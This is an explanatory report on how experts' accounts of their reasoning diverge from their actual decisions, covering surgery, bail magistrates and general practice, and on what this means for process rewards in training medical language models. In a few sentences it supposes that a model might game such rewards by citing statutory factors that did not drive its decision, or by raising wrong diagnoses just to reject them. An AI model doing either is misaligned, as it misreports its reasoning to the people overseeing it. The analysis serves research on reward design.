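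- 71% of the 14 items of clinical knowledge
- 51% of the 27 actions
- 73% of the 5 decisions

The surgeons explained how to perform only 13% of the actions. In later interviews, they covered 44% of the listed steps before the interviewer prompted them and 66% afterwards. Even with a method designed to extract everything, the average surgeon left out a third of the steps, though the surgeon may do some of those differently or not at all.

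In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged artery. Those who described the procedure unaided also had the most trouble with decisions, omitting nearly 70% of the necessary ones. The one surgeon interviewed using cognitive task analysis gave a description about 70% more complete and accurate, but some of the difference may be due to the surgeon rather than the method.

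Trials of surgical training provide good evidence that what surgeons leave out when they describe their work includes real skill. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) pooled trials that compared training based on cognitive task analysis with conventional training. Surgical trainees taught from the fuller descriptions this analysis produces scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge of the procedure and 2.06 higher on technical performance, both very large effects. Two studies of medical students found no benefit in technical performance, perhaps because students need some basic surgical skill before they can use the extra detail. Most of the tests used simulators or models instead of patients. The new courses also laid out the steps more clearly, so the recovered knowledge may not explain all of the improvement.

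Recovering what experts leave out takes a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise, and they spent about 30 hours doing this for colonoscopy.

### What magistrates said and what predicted their decisions

The surgeons left out some of what they did when they described their work. The factors that magistrates in two London courts called important were mostly not the ones that best predicted their decisions.

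Magistrates hear the vast majority of criminal cases in England and Wales. Most are part-time "lay" magistrates without legal qualifications, who sit in twos or threes. When they adjourn a case, they must either release the defendant on bail, with or without conditions such as living at a given address, or order custody. *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami's 2001 doctoral thesis, investigated how they choose. She published its study of two courts as a journal article in 2003.

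The Bail Act 1976 gives most defendants who have not been convicted a right to bail. For offences that can lead to prison, the main exceptions apply when there are substantial grounds for believing that the defendant would fail to return, commit an offence or interfere with witnesses. To judge this, magistrates must consider the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's character, past record and community ties, how well the defendant has kept to any earlier bail, and anything else that seems relevant. The Act does not say how to weigh these factors.

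For four months from November 1997, Dhami watched hearings in one court and a student assistant watched them in the other. They sat on the defence and press benches, and court staff said the magistrates were largely unaware of the study. The observers recorded up to 25 pieces of information per case, including written material that people in the public gallery cannot see. They also timed the hearings, which averaged about seven minutes in the outer London court and nearly ten in the inner London one.

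Dhami then looked for a rule that would predict whether the magistrates released a defendant unconditionally. For the outer London court, a typical version of the simplest rule asked three questions in order:

1. Did the prosecution oppose bail or ask for conditions?
2. Did the previous court impose conditions or custody?
3. Did the police impose conditions or custody?

The rule stops at the first yes and predicts conditions or custody. If every answer is no, it predicts unconditional bail. The inner London version first checked whether the defendant had a previous conviction for a similar offence, then checked the decisions of the police and the previous court.

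Dhami compared this rule with one that weighted every factor and added them up, which is closer to the careful balancing the law seems to expect. She fitted both rules to some of the cases and tested them on 60 others, repeating this ten times with different random splits.

| | Outer London | Inner London |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions observed | 159 | 183 |
| Correct if one always guesses the more common outcome | 59% | 54% |
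| Correct with a weighted sum of factors | 80% | 73% |
| Correct with the short rule | 92% | about 86% |

(The short rule's inner London result varied widely from one split to another.)

About half the magistrates answered a later questionnaire asking what information they considered important. They mostly named factors from the Act. Two from the outer London court mentioned the prosecution's request, and two mentioned the previous court's decision. Nobody in either court mentioned the police decision.

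The magistrates may have agreed with the police and prosecutors without merely copying them. The police may have weighed the same facts, as Dhami found that police decisions were correlated with defendants' previous convictions and bail records. Magistrates who carefully applied the Act would then often agree with them. Magistrates also lacked much of the information the Act told them to consider. Details of previous convictions were missing in three-quarters of cases, and there was no indication of the strength of the evidence in more than a third.

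An earlier experiment in the thesis avoids the problem of correlated facts. Dhami gave 81 magistrates invented cases in which she varied nine factors independently, so that the prosecution's request, for example, was unrelated to the seriousness of the offence. For 61 magistrates, the best short rule used a single factor. Only 13 of these 61 ranked that factor as the most important, and about seven would have done so by chance. Some may have known what swayed them and preferred not to say. One bench chairman wrote to Dhami objecting that she was "bringing race into it". The rankings therefore show that the magistrates' accounts were unreliable, but not how much of the error was sincere.

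Short rules do not describe judges' decisions well in all courts, either. In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) ran a similar comparison on 639 traffic court case files in which professional judges passed sentence. They did not find that the short rule described the decisions better than weighing the factors did.

The law requires magistrates to give reasons when they refuse bail or attach conditions, but these reasons are weak evidence of how they decided. Dhami quotes a legal commentator, White, who wrote in 1985 that it would be "a poor clerk who could not formulate a reason" within the terms of the Act. A model rewarded for citing the statutory factors could likewise learn to cite them whether or not they influenced its decision.

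### Formulas that outperform the experts they copy

One response is to ignore what experts say and train on their decisions. This assumes the decisions are good. Dhami's study could not test that assumption because it measured how well a rule predicted the magistrates' decisions, not whether defendants came back to court. One bad sign is that most magistrates were inconsistent to some degree when she showed them the same invented case twice.

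In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg measured how much such inconsistency reduces experts' accuracy. Twenty-nine clinicians had judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that weighted the scores to reproduce that clinician's judgements as closely as possible, without using the true diagnoses. On average, the formulas still matched the true diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did.

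Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, compared this result with several others in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). One came from a university department that tried to predict how its teachers would later rate its graduate students. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none.

| Source of the prediction | Psychotic or neurotic | Later ratings of students |
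|---|---|---|
| The experts | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Formulas fitted to the experts' judgements | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Random weights, with each factor counting in the right direction | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Formula fitted to real outcomes, tested on new cases | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The formulas fitted to experts do better because they remove inconsistency. An expert's judgement is partly a steady policy, such as taking high scores on certain scales as a sign of psychosis, and partly whatever makes the expert treat similar cases differently, such as tiredness or the case they saw just before. The formula keeps the policy and drops the rest. With every term a correlation, the relationship is:

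expert's accuracy = (A × formula's accuracy) + (√(1 − A²) × accuracy of the remainder)

A is how closely the expert agrees with the formula, and the remainder is the part of the expert's judgement that the formula does not capture. Suppose A is 0.8 and the formula's accuracy is 0.5. If the remainder is pure noise, the expert's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, which is lower than the formula's. But the remainder may also contain knowledge, such as a detail in the patient's history that the formula leaves out. If the remainder correlates with the truth at 0.3, the expert's accuracy rises to 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.58, which is higher than the formula's. The two are equally accurate when that correlation is about 0.17.

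Whether a formula should replace an expert depends on whether the expert's departures from their usual policy reflect knowledge the formula lacks. In Goldberg's study, the clinicians and the formulas had the same test scores, so the clinicians had little extra knowledge to use. But a surgeon can feel resistance in the bowel, and a list of scores doesn't include that information.

The success of random and equal weights is more surprising. In these tasks the exact weights mattered little once someone had chosen relevant factors and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes concluded that experts are much better at choosing what information to consider than at combining it. Their testimony can therefore help identify the relevant factors, even if they cannot say how they reach a decision.

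### Asking experts for a rubric

A rubric that a surgeon writes at a desk is the least reliable kind of report. Ericsson and Simon's distinction suggests asking experts to think aloud while they work on real cases, then questioning them about particular moments. "What would have made you stop there?" is a better question than "How do you do this?", partly because the surgeons omitted decisions more often than anything else.

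Several experts will mention more decisions between them than one would, but they are still likely to leave many out. Suppose each surgeon mentions 27% of the decisions, the average in the cricothyrotomy lessons. If three surgeons overlooked decisions independently, together they would mention 1 − 0.73³, or 61%. The real figure is likely lower, because surgeons with similar training probably stop noticing the same things. A rubric built from their accounts will therefore have gaps, so a scorer should not penalise a step merely because no expert listed it.

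The bail study suggests a way to test the criteria that experts do list. The developer can change one fact in an otherwise identical case, such as the strength of the defendant's community ties, and see whether the experts' decisions change. If they do not, the criterion does not describe how those experts decide. It may still belong in the rubric because the law requires it, but the experts themselves may not meet that standard, so agreement with their past decisions is the wrong test of the model.

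The results from the formulas suggest dividing the scoring between experts and a fixed rule. Experts can choose the criteria, say whether a higher rating on each should raise or lower the total, and rate a piece of work on each. The rule can then combine the ratings, using weights fitted to real outcomes if there are enough of them and equal weights otherwise. In the student-rating example, equal weights did better than fitted weights, 0.48 against 0.38, so fitting weights to a small set of outcomes can be worse than not fitting them at all. Experts should also be able to override the total and record why, since some of their overrides will reflect knowledge that the rubric lacks.

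## General practitioners: an ethnography of how evidence reaches decisions

Medical schools teach a general procedure for basing decisions on research, and professional bodies publish guidelines for particular diseases. A developer could reward a model for following the steps in either. John Gabbay and Andrée le May spent two years watching how well-regarded clinicians in English general practice made decisions. They never saw anyone follow the general procedure, and hardly ever saw anyone look at a guideline.

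### The five steps

The procedure belongs to evidence-based medicine, a movement that got its name in 1991 and set out to make doctors rely more on research and less on intuition. Its advocates first described five steps in 1992, and Dawes, Summerskill and colleagues (2005), in *Sicily statement on evidence-based practice*, recommended that all the health professions build their training on them:

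1. Ask: turn an uncertainty into a question that research can answer.
2. Acquire: search systematically for the best evidence.
3. Appraise: judge whether the evidence is valid and relevant.
4. Apply: use the result in practice.
5. Assess: evaluate one's own performance.

Suppose a general practitioner (GP) sees a 75-year-old woman with heart failure who is still breathless on her current tablets. He might ask whether adding a drug to the usual treatment keeps people like her out of hospital. He would search for trials, check that the trials assigned treatments at random and that their patients resembled his own, and discuss the likely benefits and side effects with her. Later he would review how well he had handled the question.

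A list like this is easy to turn into a rubric. Dawes and colleagues name ways to test students on each step, and developers have since trained a medical language model to follow the steps. But Dawes and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors cannot realistically find and appraise evidence for every gap in their knowledge, and that in 2005 ready-made summaries covered only a small proportion of clinical questions. They add that applying evidence takes tacit knowledge. A list of warning signs helps a junior doctor spot a seriously ill child, but an experienced doctor recognises one faster. They also note that there is often no "correct" decision to check the result against.

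The hardest part is noticing and admitting uncertainty, which teachers sometimes call "step 0". It comes before the list begins, because a doctor who feels sure has no reason to start.

### Two years in a general practice

Gabbay and le May (2004), in *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed “mindlines?”*, report an ethnography, a study in which researchers spend a long time watching people work and talking to them. They chose two practices reputed to be among the best in their areas. They did most of the research at "Lawndale", their name for a rural teaching practice in the south of England, where they studied nine doctors, three nurses and a phlebotomist on and off for two years. They sat in on consultations, home visits and nurses' clinics, and typically asked clinicians afterwards why they had acted in a particular way. They also attended nearly 30 meetings and spent time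 in the coffee room. As a check, they made a shorter visit to "Urbchester", an inner-city practice in the north.

The clinicians did not go through the textbook steps, "not once in the whole time we were observing them". The researchers also never saw them read a guideline, except when someone pointed to a laminated one on the wall to explain something to a patient or to the researchers. The GPs had easy access to medical reference systems on the practice's computers, but estimated that they used them less than once a week, mostly to print information for patients. The researchers never saw anyone use one to solve a clinical problem on the spot.

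The clinicians said they read guidelines at other times. One partner said he leafed through new ones when they arrived in the post, to reassure himself that nothing major in his practice needed to change. Nurses said they turned to a guideline for an unfamiliar problem and rarely looked at it again once they knew the procedure. The researchers mostly could not check these accounts.

The finding is about whether clinicians looked things up, and their decisions may or may not have agreed with the evidence. A doctor who read a guideline on Sunday and applied it from memory on Monday would look the same to an observer as one who had never read it. Observers also cannot see a doctor silently weighing up a trial. But the clinicians knew researchers were watching how they used evidence, which would probably make them consult it more than usual.

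### How mindlines form

Gabbay and le May concluded that the clinicians relied on "mindlines", meaning collectively reinforced, internalised, tacit guidelines. Clinicians build them from early training, their own and their colleagues' experience, brief reading, and conversations with patients, drug company representatives and respected specialists. The doctors at Lawndale put most effort into working out whom to trust. Once they trusted someone, they rarely asked whether that person's advice came from research.

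One partner, for example, wrote the practice's protocol for heart failure. She took most of it from guidelines by a local hospital team under a respected cardiologist, who she assumed had "drawn upon all the evidence". She also read two sets of published guidelines and drew on her own clinical practice. Her colleagues debated whether the protocol was practical, whether it fitted their patients and routines, whether it might bring in more money, and what the computer system could record. They hardly questioned the science. Some had assumed she had used the national framework for heart disease and were not concerned to learn that she had not. By the time such a protocol was on the computer as a set of prompts, the clinicians often no longer needed them, because they had already learned the content by discussing it.

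Mindlines also change. Lawndale's policy on statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, began with decisions by individual doctors, who compared them in informal chats. One partner then led an audit, the others argued about it, and someone agreed to read up on the details and report back. The senior partner admitted that his younger colleagues "would gently point out" where he was out of date. Patients could change a mindline too, through what they had read or what had happened to their relatives. When clinicians had no mindline for a case, they read up or asked around afterwards so that they would have one next time.

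Psychologists had already described rules of thumb in medicine, such as "treat any fever in this region as malaria until a test says otherwise". Gabbay and le May think mindlines are more complex than these rules and closer to what psychologists call scripts, which are learned sequences of thought and action that people find almost impossible to put into words. Mindlines are more flexible than scripts, though, and depend more on contact with colleagues. Someone collecting steps to reward might get a rule of thumb from one doctor in an afternoon, but a mindline includes exceptions and recent corrections that no single member of the practice may be able to list.

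The study provides little evidence on whether mindlines are good for patients, because Gabbay and le May did not measure patient outcomes or compare the practice's decisions with a standard. Researchers can answer that question by testing protocols in trials. The ethnography also rests mainly on one practice. Gabbay and le May knew of others where partners used more online information, or where partners barely talked to one another and so had nobody to correct a bad habit.

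### Later studies that watched clinicians

*10 years of mindlines* (Wieringa and Greenhalgh, 2015) reviewed 340 publications that used the term "mindlines" or cited the original article. At least 195 never used the term, and the reviewers classed 133 as mainly mentioning the idea without explaining it. They put 76 in a group that used mindlines to account for what clinicians do in practice, though many of these seemed to mean no more than asking a colleague. An ethnography of prescribing by Grant, Sullivan and Dowell (2013) came closer to the original idea. It found that GPs rarely looked up medicines and instead relied on personal lists, which they updated through experience, specialist advice and talks with colleagues and the practice pharmacist.

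Dutch researchers Zwolsman, van Dijk and Wieringa de Waard (2013) measured a similar pattern in *Observations of evidence-based medicine in general practice*. They watched 34 GPs, half of them trainees, in 147 consultations about new problems, without telling the doctors beforehand what they were looking for. They defined evidence-based medicine more broadly than the five steps, as combining research evidence, clinical experience and the patient's situation and preferences. They saw a doctor actively search for evidence in fewer than 3% of consultations. They observed all three elements in only one consultation, and none of the three in a third of consultations.

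When the observers interviewed the doctors afterwards, the doctors could explain some of this unspoken reasoning, but they did not always know where their knowledge came from. One said "Sometimes I am guessing", and several felt the need to look something up or even to revise a decision. The observers rarely saw a doctor openly take a patient's circumstances into account, except on minor details. One GP, for example, told a plasterer with bad knees to take it easy without mentioning what this would mean for his job. This is evidence against the idea that doctors depart from the textbook to fit care to the patient.

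Evidence use looks different in hospitals. Lander and Balka (2019), in *Exploring How Evidence is Used in Care Through an Organizational Ethnography*, report 168 hours of observation at two teaching hospitals, mostly spent shadowing six teams of doctors and medical students. The project began with an administrator's complaint that doctors did not follow guidelines. The observer saw staff reading evidence as they worked, often on their phones. Guidelines were one of several sources, and staff mostly used UpToDate, an online service that summarises research and makes recommendations.

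In one case, a laboratory had grown bacteria from a tube draining a patient's kidney, and a medical student thought the patient needed antibiotics. She and a senior trainee searched several sources, but most of the advice was about bladder catheters. They eventually found an entry that recommended changing the tube instead of treatment for patients without symptoms. The patient had no fever, so they decided against antibiotics and planned to try to get the tube changed. They had asked a question, searched and applied the result, but left most of the appraisal to whoever wrote the summaries.

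Students and junior doctors mostly read summaries, while the senior doctors in charge mostly cited experience and journal articles from memory. This fits the idea that clinicians absorb evidence into mindlines as they gain experience. Lander and Balka offer other explanations for the contrast with Lawndale, including smartphones and younger doctors' training in evidence-based medicine. People may also have looked things up more because they were being watched. Even so, "not once" clearly does not hold for clinicians in general.

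The teams also followed recommendations they did not believe were backed by evidence. A doctor in charge of a pressure chamber defended giving two patients three sessions for mild carbon monoxide poisoning by saying there was "absolutely no evidence but it is standard of care so we'll do it".

Observation has its own weakness, because observers misread doctors' reasons. For *Applying evidence-based medicine in general practice*, Welink, Van Roy and colleagues (2020) filmed consultations by 22 pairs of GP supervisors and trainees in Belgium and the Netherlands. They showed each clip to the doctor in it and to the other member of the pair, asked both to explain the decision, and compared the answers.

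| How well the observer's explanation matched the doctor's own | Cases |
|---|---|
| Completely | 4 |
| Mostly | 13 |
| Partially | 36 |
| Barely | 26 |
| Not at all | 6 |

In one clip, a trainee held off from giving an injection. Her supervisor thought this was because she was not yet ready to do one unsupervised, but the trainee said she was following the standard order of painkillers, then physiotherapy, then an injection. A pair's explanations matched less well when the doctor had relied on a mindline, and better when the two had already discussed the topic. The doctor's own explanation was not a reliable standard either, since many struggled to recall their reasons when they watched themselves. Anyone who labels the steps of clinical work from recordings faces the same difficulty, probably without having worked beside the doctor for months.

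Some researchers now want to study reasoning as something that doctors do together with their surroundings. In *Cognition in the Clinic*, Cupido, Woods and colleagues (2026) argue for using cognitive ethnography in family medicine. The method comes from Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard a navy ship and argued that the thinking was distributed across the crew, their charts and their instruments. Cupido and colleagues describe a study in progress at an urban clinic, where an observer watches experienced family doctors and then interviews them. They chose an observer without clinical training to limit the observer's part in the clinic's work, which also kept the observer from focusing on whether diagnoses were right. To ease worries about being judged, they told the doctors that the study was about how they solved problems and would not evaluate their performance. This design cannot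 measure how well family doctors solve problems, though it may show how they go about it.

### Studies that only asked

Interview studies are quicker, but they record what clinicians say they do, which may not match what they do. In *What if the patient has a severe reaction* (2024), a Norwegian study about removing mistaken penicillin-allergy labels from patients' records, all the clinicians interviewed said they followed the national guideline. None had noticed that the health authorities had taken it offline as outdated more than a year earlier.

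Kingdon, Greenfield and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 British clinicians for *Clinicians’ decision-making about broad-spectrum antibiotic prescribing for suspected maternal sepsis during childbirth*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and guidelines tell staff to start antibiotics quickly when a woman in labour shows certain signs. Labour itself can produce some of these signs. For example, one British guideline treats a blood lactate of 2.0 as a marker of sepsis, but the exertion of giving birth is likely to raise lactate.

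The clinicians described nearly the reverse of Lawndale. They said they followed the guideline even when it went against their own judgement. "You don't have to think it; it's not really a decision," one obstetrician said. Twenty-one of the 24 believed overtreatment occurs, though only nine called it a problem. In the team's earlier study of 22,662 births, 839 women received treatment for suspected sepsis during labour, and blood cultures from 36 of them (4%) grew a harmful organism. Some of the others may still have had an infection, because cultures miss cases.

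Kingdon and colleagues think that years of sepsis campaigns have shaped the clinicians' mindlines, so that withholding antibiotics now feels "brave". If so, a mindline can consist of a written procedure plus the fear of departing from it. In intensive care, by contrast, Stewart, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Guidelines vs mindlines* that such beliefs often worked against guidelines. Clinicians valued a rapid test for the cause of pneumonia in principle, but were often reluctant to use its results to change or reduce antibiotics. Some remembered being "burned" by an earlier decision not to prescribe. In both settings, the clinicians' accounts suggest that the fear of missing an infection had more influence than the written guidance. Neither set of interviews can show how often this fear changed a prescription.

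### A failure to use evidence, or a division of labour

Many advocates of evidence-based medicine see the gap simply as a failure. Dawes and colleagues warn that care given in ignorance of research misses chances to help patients and may seriously harm them. Wyer, Gabbay and Suh (2024), in *Why all clinical guideline recommendations are ‘Conditional’*, cite a 2003 finding that only about half of eligible patients in the United States were receiving the care that guidelines recommended. The shortfall includes justified exceptions as well as lapses from ignorance and forgetfulness, but it is hard to believe that half of the patients were exceptions.

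The strongest example of harm in Wieringa and Greenhalgh's review comes from Tanzania, where clinicians diagnosed malaria far too often. A study there traced this to shared beliefs that malaria is easier to diagnose than the alternatives, that it is a more acceptable diagnosis, and that missing it is indefensible. Paul Glasziou, a leading figure in evidence-based medicine, worried that mindlines could supply "counterfeit evidence". Gabbay and le May share some of this concern and have warned that mindlines can spread "collective folly".

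Wieringa and Greenhalgh reply that mindlines have checks of their own. Colleagues have to agree on a belief, and clinicians find out whether it works when they treat real patients. The second check is weak where patients tend to recover anyway. If a patient with a viral fever is given malaria drugs and recovers, the recovery seems to confirm the malaria diagnosis. One of the clinicians in the sepsis study similarly said that when women improve within a day of starting antibiotics, nobody can tell whether the drugs were the reason.

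Wyer and colleagues, who include Gabbay, also defend clinicians by pointing to the limits of guidelines. They estimate that it takes 8 to 11 years to get from planning a decisive trial to putting its result into a guideline, and practice may have changed by then. Researchers try to isolate one question, while a clinician has to deal with several illnesses, the patient's circumstances and the available resources at once. An audit may also miss a guideline's influence, because clinicians blend the guideline with other knowledge before they use it. Observers of respected guideline panels in three countries found that even the panel members drew on their own mindlines as they interpreted the evidence.

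On this view, the five steps suit guideline writers better than clinicians who see patients. Gabbay and le May argue that ordinary clinicians have neither the time nor, usually, the skills to review research thoroughly, so their real skill is learning from reliable people. They suggest focusing appraisal training on the opinion leaders whom others trust. The official position is similar. Dawes and colleagues expect every practitioner to understand the principles and carry out evidence-based policies, but they expect advanced appraisal skills mainly from teachers, commissioners and leaders.

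This division of labour works only if someone actually appraises the evidence. At Lawndale, the partners trusted the doctor who wrote the heart failure protocol, and she trusted the cardiologist's team. Nobody in the practice checked that team's work. The arrangement may have produced excellent care, but the clinicians had little way of knowing whether it did.

A GP can reasonably cite lack of time for not following the five steps, but a language model can search and read in seconds. The steps may therefore suit a model better than they suit the people who learn them at medical school. The model is most likely to go wrong when applying the evidence, because that step depends on information that a GP may pick up in the room or already know about the patient, but that the model may never receive. A reward for completing all five steps would not reveal that this information was missing.

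## Medical language models: rewarding the textbook steps of clinical reasoning

Gabbay and le May never saw a clinician at Lawndale go through the five steps of evidence-based medicine, but developers can train a language model to do so on every question. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *FaithMed* and found that the model's answers became more accurate. Three months later, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) reported in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* that teaching a model to write out the pathways in cancer guidelines had lowered its accuracy by 14 percentage points.

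### Turning five steps into fifteen criteria

FaithMed uses two small versions of Qwen3, an openly available language model, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They answer medical exam questions using a tool that searches research papers, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. At each turn, the model writes some reasoning, then either searches or gives its answer.

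Working with clinicians, Zhang and colleagues wrote 26 yes-or-no criteria for the five steps: ask, acquire, appraise, apply and assess. They had a language model judge 300 pieces of reasoning by a stronger model against these criteria, then revised the list by fixed rules:

- If the scores on two criteria had a correlation above 0.70, merge them.
- If a criterion did not apply more than 80% of the time, rewrite it.
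- If the reasoning met a criterion more than 95% or less than 5% of the time, remove it.

After three rounds, 15 criteria remained, three for each step, and a medical expert made the final edits. These rules keep the criteria that best distinguish one piece of model-written reasoning from another, regardless of whether meeting them leads to better answers. If the stronger model almost never made a certain safety check, the rules would remove the criterion for that check, however much the check mattered to patients.

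During training, another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, judges each turn against the criteria that fit it. The judge uses the "ask" criteria for the first turn and the "acquire" criteria for any search. It uses the "appraise" and "apply" criteria once the model being trained has evidence to read, and the "assess" criteria for the turn that gives the answer.

One question described a hospital patient with a lung infection, and the answer depended on how many of the SIRS criteria he met, which are thresholds for signs of inflammation such as temperature and breathing rate. An untrained model searched for the symptoms and treatment of the infection, while the trained model searched for the thresholds.

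Other criteria reward a display of good reasoning. To earn credit for avoiding a hasty conclusion, the model has to name a tempting wrong diagnosis, say what counts against it and switch to a better one. A model that recognises the right diagnosis immediately gets no credit, and a model in training could learn to raise wrong diagnoses just to reject them. Zhang and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" when the retrieved evidence supports it, whereas in AI safety the word usually means that the reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

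The training signal for each step combines two scores:

signal = answer score + 0.05 × step score

The answer score compares attempts within a group, as DeepSeek's training does, with eight attempts at each question. If four are right, each right attempt gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The step score compares a step with others that the model took after seeing similar evidence. A step that is 1.5 standard deviations better than those others adds 0.05 × 1.5, or 0.075, to the answer score. A search that good in a failed attempt therefore still gets a signal of −0.925.

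The step score matters most when all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, because the answer score is then zero and the steps provide the only signal. With FaithMed, a model can therefore learn to search better even from questions it always gets wrong, from which it would learn nothing under outcome supervision.

### What the step rewards changed

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on seven medical benchmarks. These are the average accuracies:

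| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (search tool only) | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Right answers | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Right answers and one process score per attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Right answers and a score for each step (FaithMed) | 47.8% | 61.2% |

FaithMed scores 6.8 and 4.7 points higher than training on answers alone, or about 5.8 on average. The paper's abstract gives this average, but its introduction gives 10.8, which the results do not support.

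One process score for the whole attempt added almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues explain that, with a single score, an early search gets credit or blame for what the model does several turns later.

The 4B model's improvement was uneven. It gained 17.5 points on a test of medical calculations, and without that test its average gain would be about 2.5 points. On MMLU-Pro-Health, a test of medical knowledge, its accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5%. The 1.7B model improved on all seven benchmarks.

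The advantage from step scores also shrank, to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one, when the models were first trained to imitate successful searches by DeepSeek-R1. FaithMed may therefore partly teach models how to use a search tool, which they can also learn from examples.

The models met more of the 15 criteria after training. The 4B model's score for acquiring evidence rose from 30.2% to 53.9%, and its score for assessing its own conclusion rose from 9.0% to 19.1%. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because training rewarded the models for meeting those same criteria. Zhang and colleagues checked the judge against a second language model, and the two agreed on 80% of verdicts, or 0.52 after correcting for chance. But this doesn't show that doctors would agree with either model. The gains in accuracy are better evidence, especially those on the three benchmarks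 that Zhang and colleagues kept out of the training. The 4B model's accuracy rose by 5.8 and 6.2 points on two of these and fell by 2.6 points on the third.

### Several pathways to one answer

FaithMed rewards general habits, such as searching for the fact that would settle a question. Bhatt and Zitnik used more specific rewards, based on cancer guidelines. Many of these guidelines are decision trees, in which a doctor answers questions about the stage of the disease, earlier treatment and the patient's general condition, and each answer leads down a branch towards a recommendation. Bhatt and Zitnik call the resulting sequence of conditions and actions a "decision flow"; this report uses the term "pathway".

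They identify two difficulties with rewarding pathways and illustrate them by asking when clinicians should use a high-sensitivity troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle, for chest pain. One is path multiplicity, where several valid routes lead to the same correct decision. A British guideline and a Brazilian one set out different sequences of considerations but support the same answer. If developers reward a model only for matching the British sequence, they will penalise it for following the Brazilian one.

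The complete answer also contains more than the last step of either sequence, so a model could follow one of them correctly and still give an incomplete or wrong answer. Bhatt and Zitnik use the term "path–answer gap" to describe how a valid route through a guideline may not lead to the right answer for a given case.

Most of their training questions came from *MedGUIDE* (2025), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about invented cancer patients. Its developers built it from 55 decision trees published by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American body. One question describes a 72-year-old woman whose lung cancer has returned after two kinds of chemotherapy and who is now very unwell. A trained model wrote a pathway of two steps, relapse after treatment and poor general condition. Both are correct, but three of the seven options offer palliative care:

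- palliative care alone
- palliative care, with possible single-drug chemotherapy or radiotherapy
- palliative care, with possible chemotherapy, targeted therapy or radiotherapy

The written pathway does not distinguish between these options. The model chose the second, which is the guideline's recommendation, but that choice required information missing from the model's written steps.

Bhatt and Zitnik compared several ways of training Qwen3-14B. Accuracy in the table is MedGUIDE's weighted measure. For guideline adherence, another language model, GPT-5.4, scored how closely the written pathway matched the annotated one, whether or not the answer was right.

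| Training | Accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitating answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Imitating answers, then reinforcement learning on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitating answers and pathways | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Imitating answers and pathways, then reinforcement learning on both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER, their new method | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Imitating the annotated pathways greatly improved adherence but reduced accuracy from 78.0 to 64.0. Reinforcement learning recovered only 4.2 points of the loss.

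*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) explains that the right answer to a MedGUIDE question is the option the decision tree leads to, so a model that followed the tree correctly to its end would get every question right. The models that imitated pathways became worse at saying what the guideline recommends. Their results therefore cannot show that guidelines give bad advice for some patients.

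Bhatt and Zitnik attribute the loss to the path–answer gap and to training on only one pathway per case. Pathways that stop short of the recommendation, as in the lung cancer example, may account for some of it. The training method may also have contributed, because imitation normally trains the model on every word of the pathway, which can run to dozens, while the answer is a single letter. A model that writes its pathway first may also stick with a wrong branch when it answers. The comparison does not separate these causes.

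It does suggest that imitation did more damage than the pathway reward. Reinforcement learning increased accuracy by 4.2 points with that reward and 2.1 points without it, although the model trained with the reward had lost more accuracy beforehand and so had more to regain.

### Paying for the pathway only when the answer is right

In GUIDER, one model works under two different prompts. Under the first, it learns to imitate annotated pathways and proposes four for each case. Under the second, it writes its own pathway and answer without seeing those proposals. The training program then calculates a reward:

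1. It finds each proposal's coverage, meaning the share of steps in the annotated pathway that the proposal contains.
2. It gives each proposal a weight in proportion to e^(coverage ÷ 0.2). The 0.2 is a setting called the temperature, and a low temperature concentrates the weight on proposals with high coverage.
3. It measures the overlap between each proposal and the model's own pathway, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number that appear in either.
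4. It multiplies weight, coverage and overlap for each proposal and adds up the results to get the process reward.
5. If the answer is right, the total reward is 1 + 0.2 × the process reward. If the answer is wrong, the total is 0.

With two proposals, and no extra scaling of the coverage scores, the calculation might look like this:

| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.0 | 0.5 |
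| e^(coverage ÷ 0.2) | 148.4 | 12.2 |
| Weight | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Overlap with the model's pathway | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Weight × coverage × overlap | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The process reward is 0.40, so a right answer earns 1 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 1.08, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

The last rule stops a model from earning credit by reciting a guideline and then answering wrongly. It also limits how much accuracy the model would give up for the pathway credit. In the earlier example, the two routes were right 70% and 85% of the time. A bonus given only for right answers had to exceed about 0.21 before training favoured the less accurate route, and the bonus here is 0.08.

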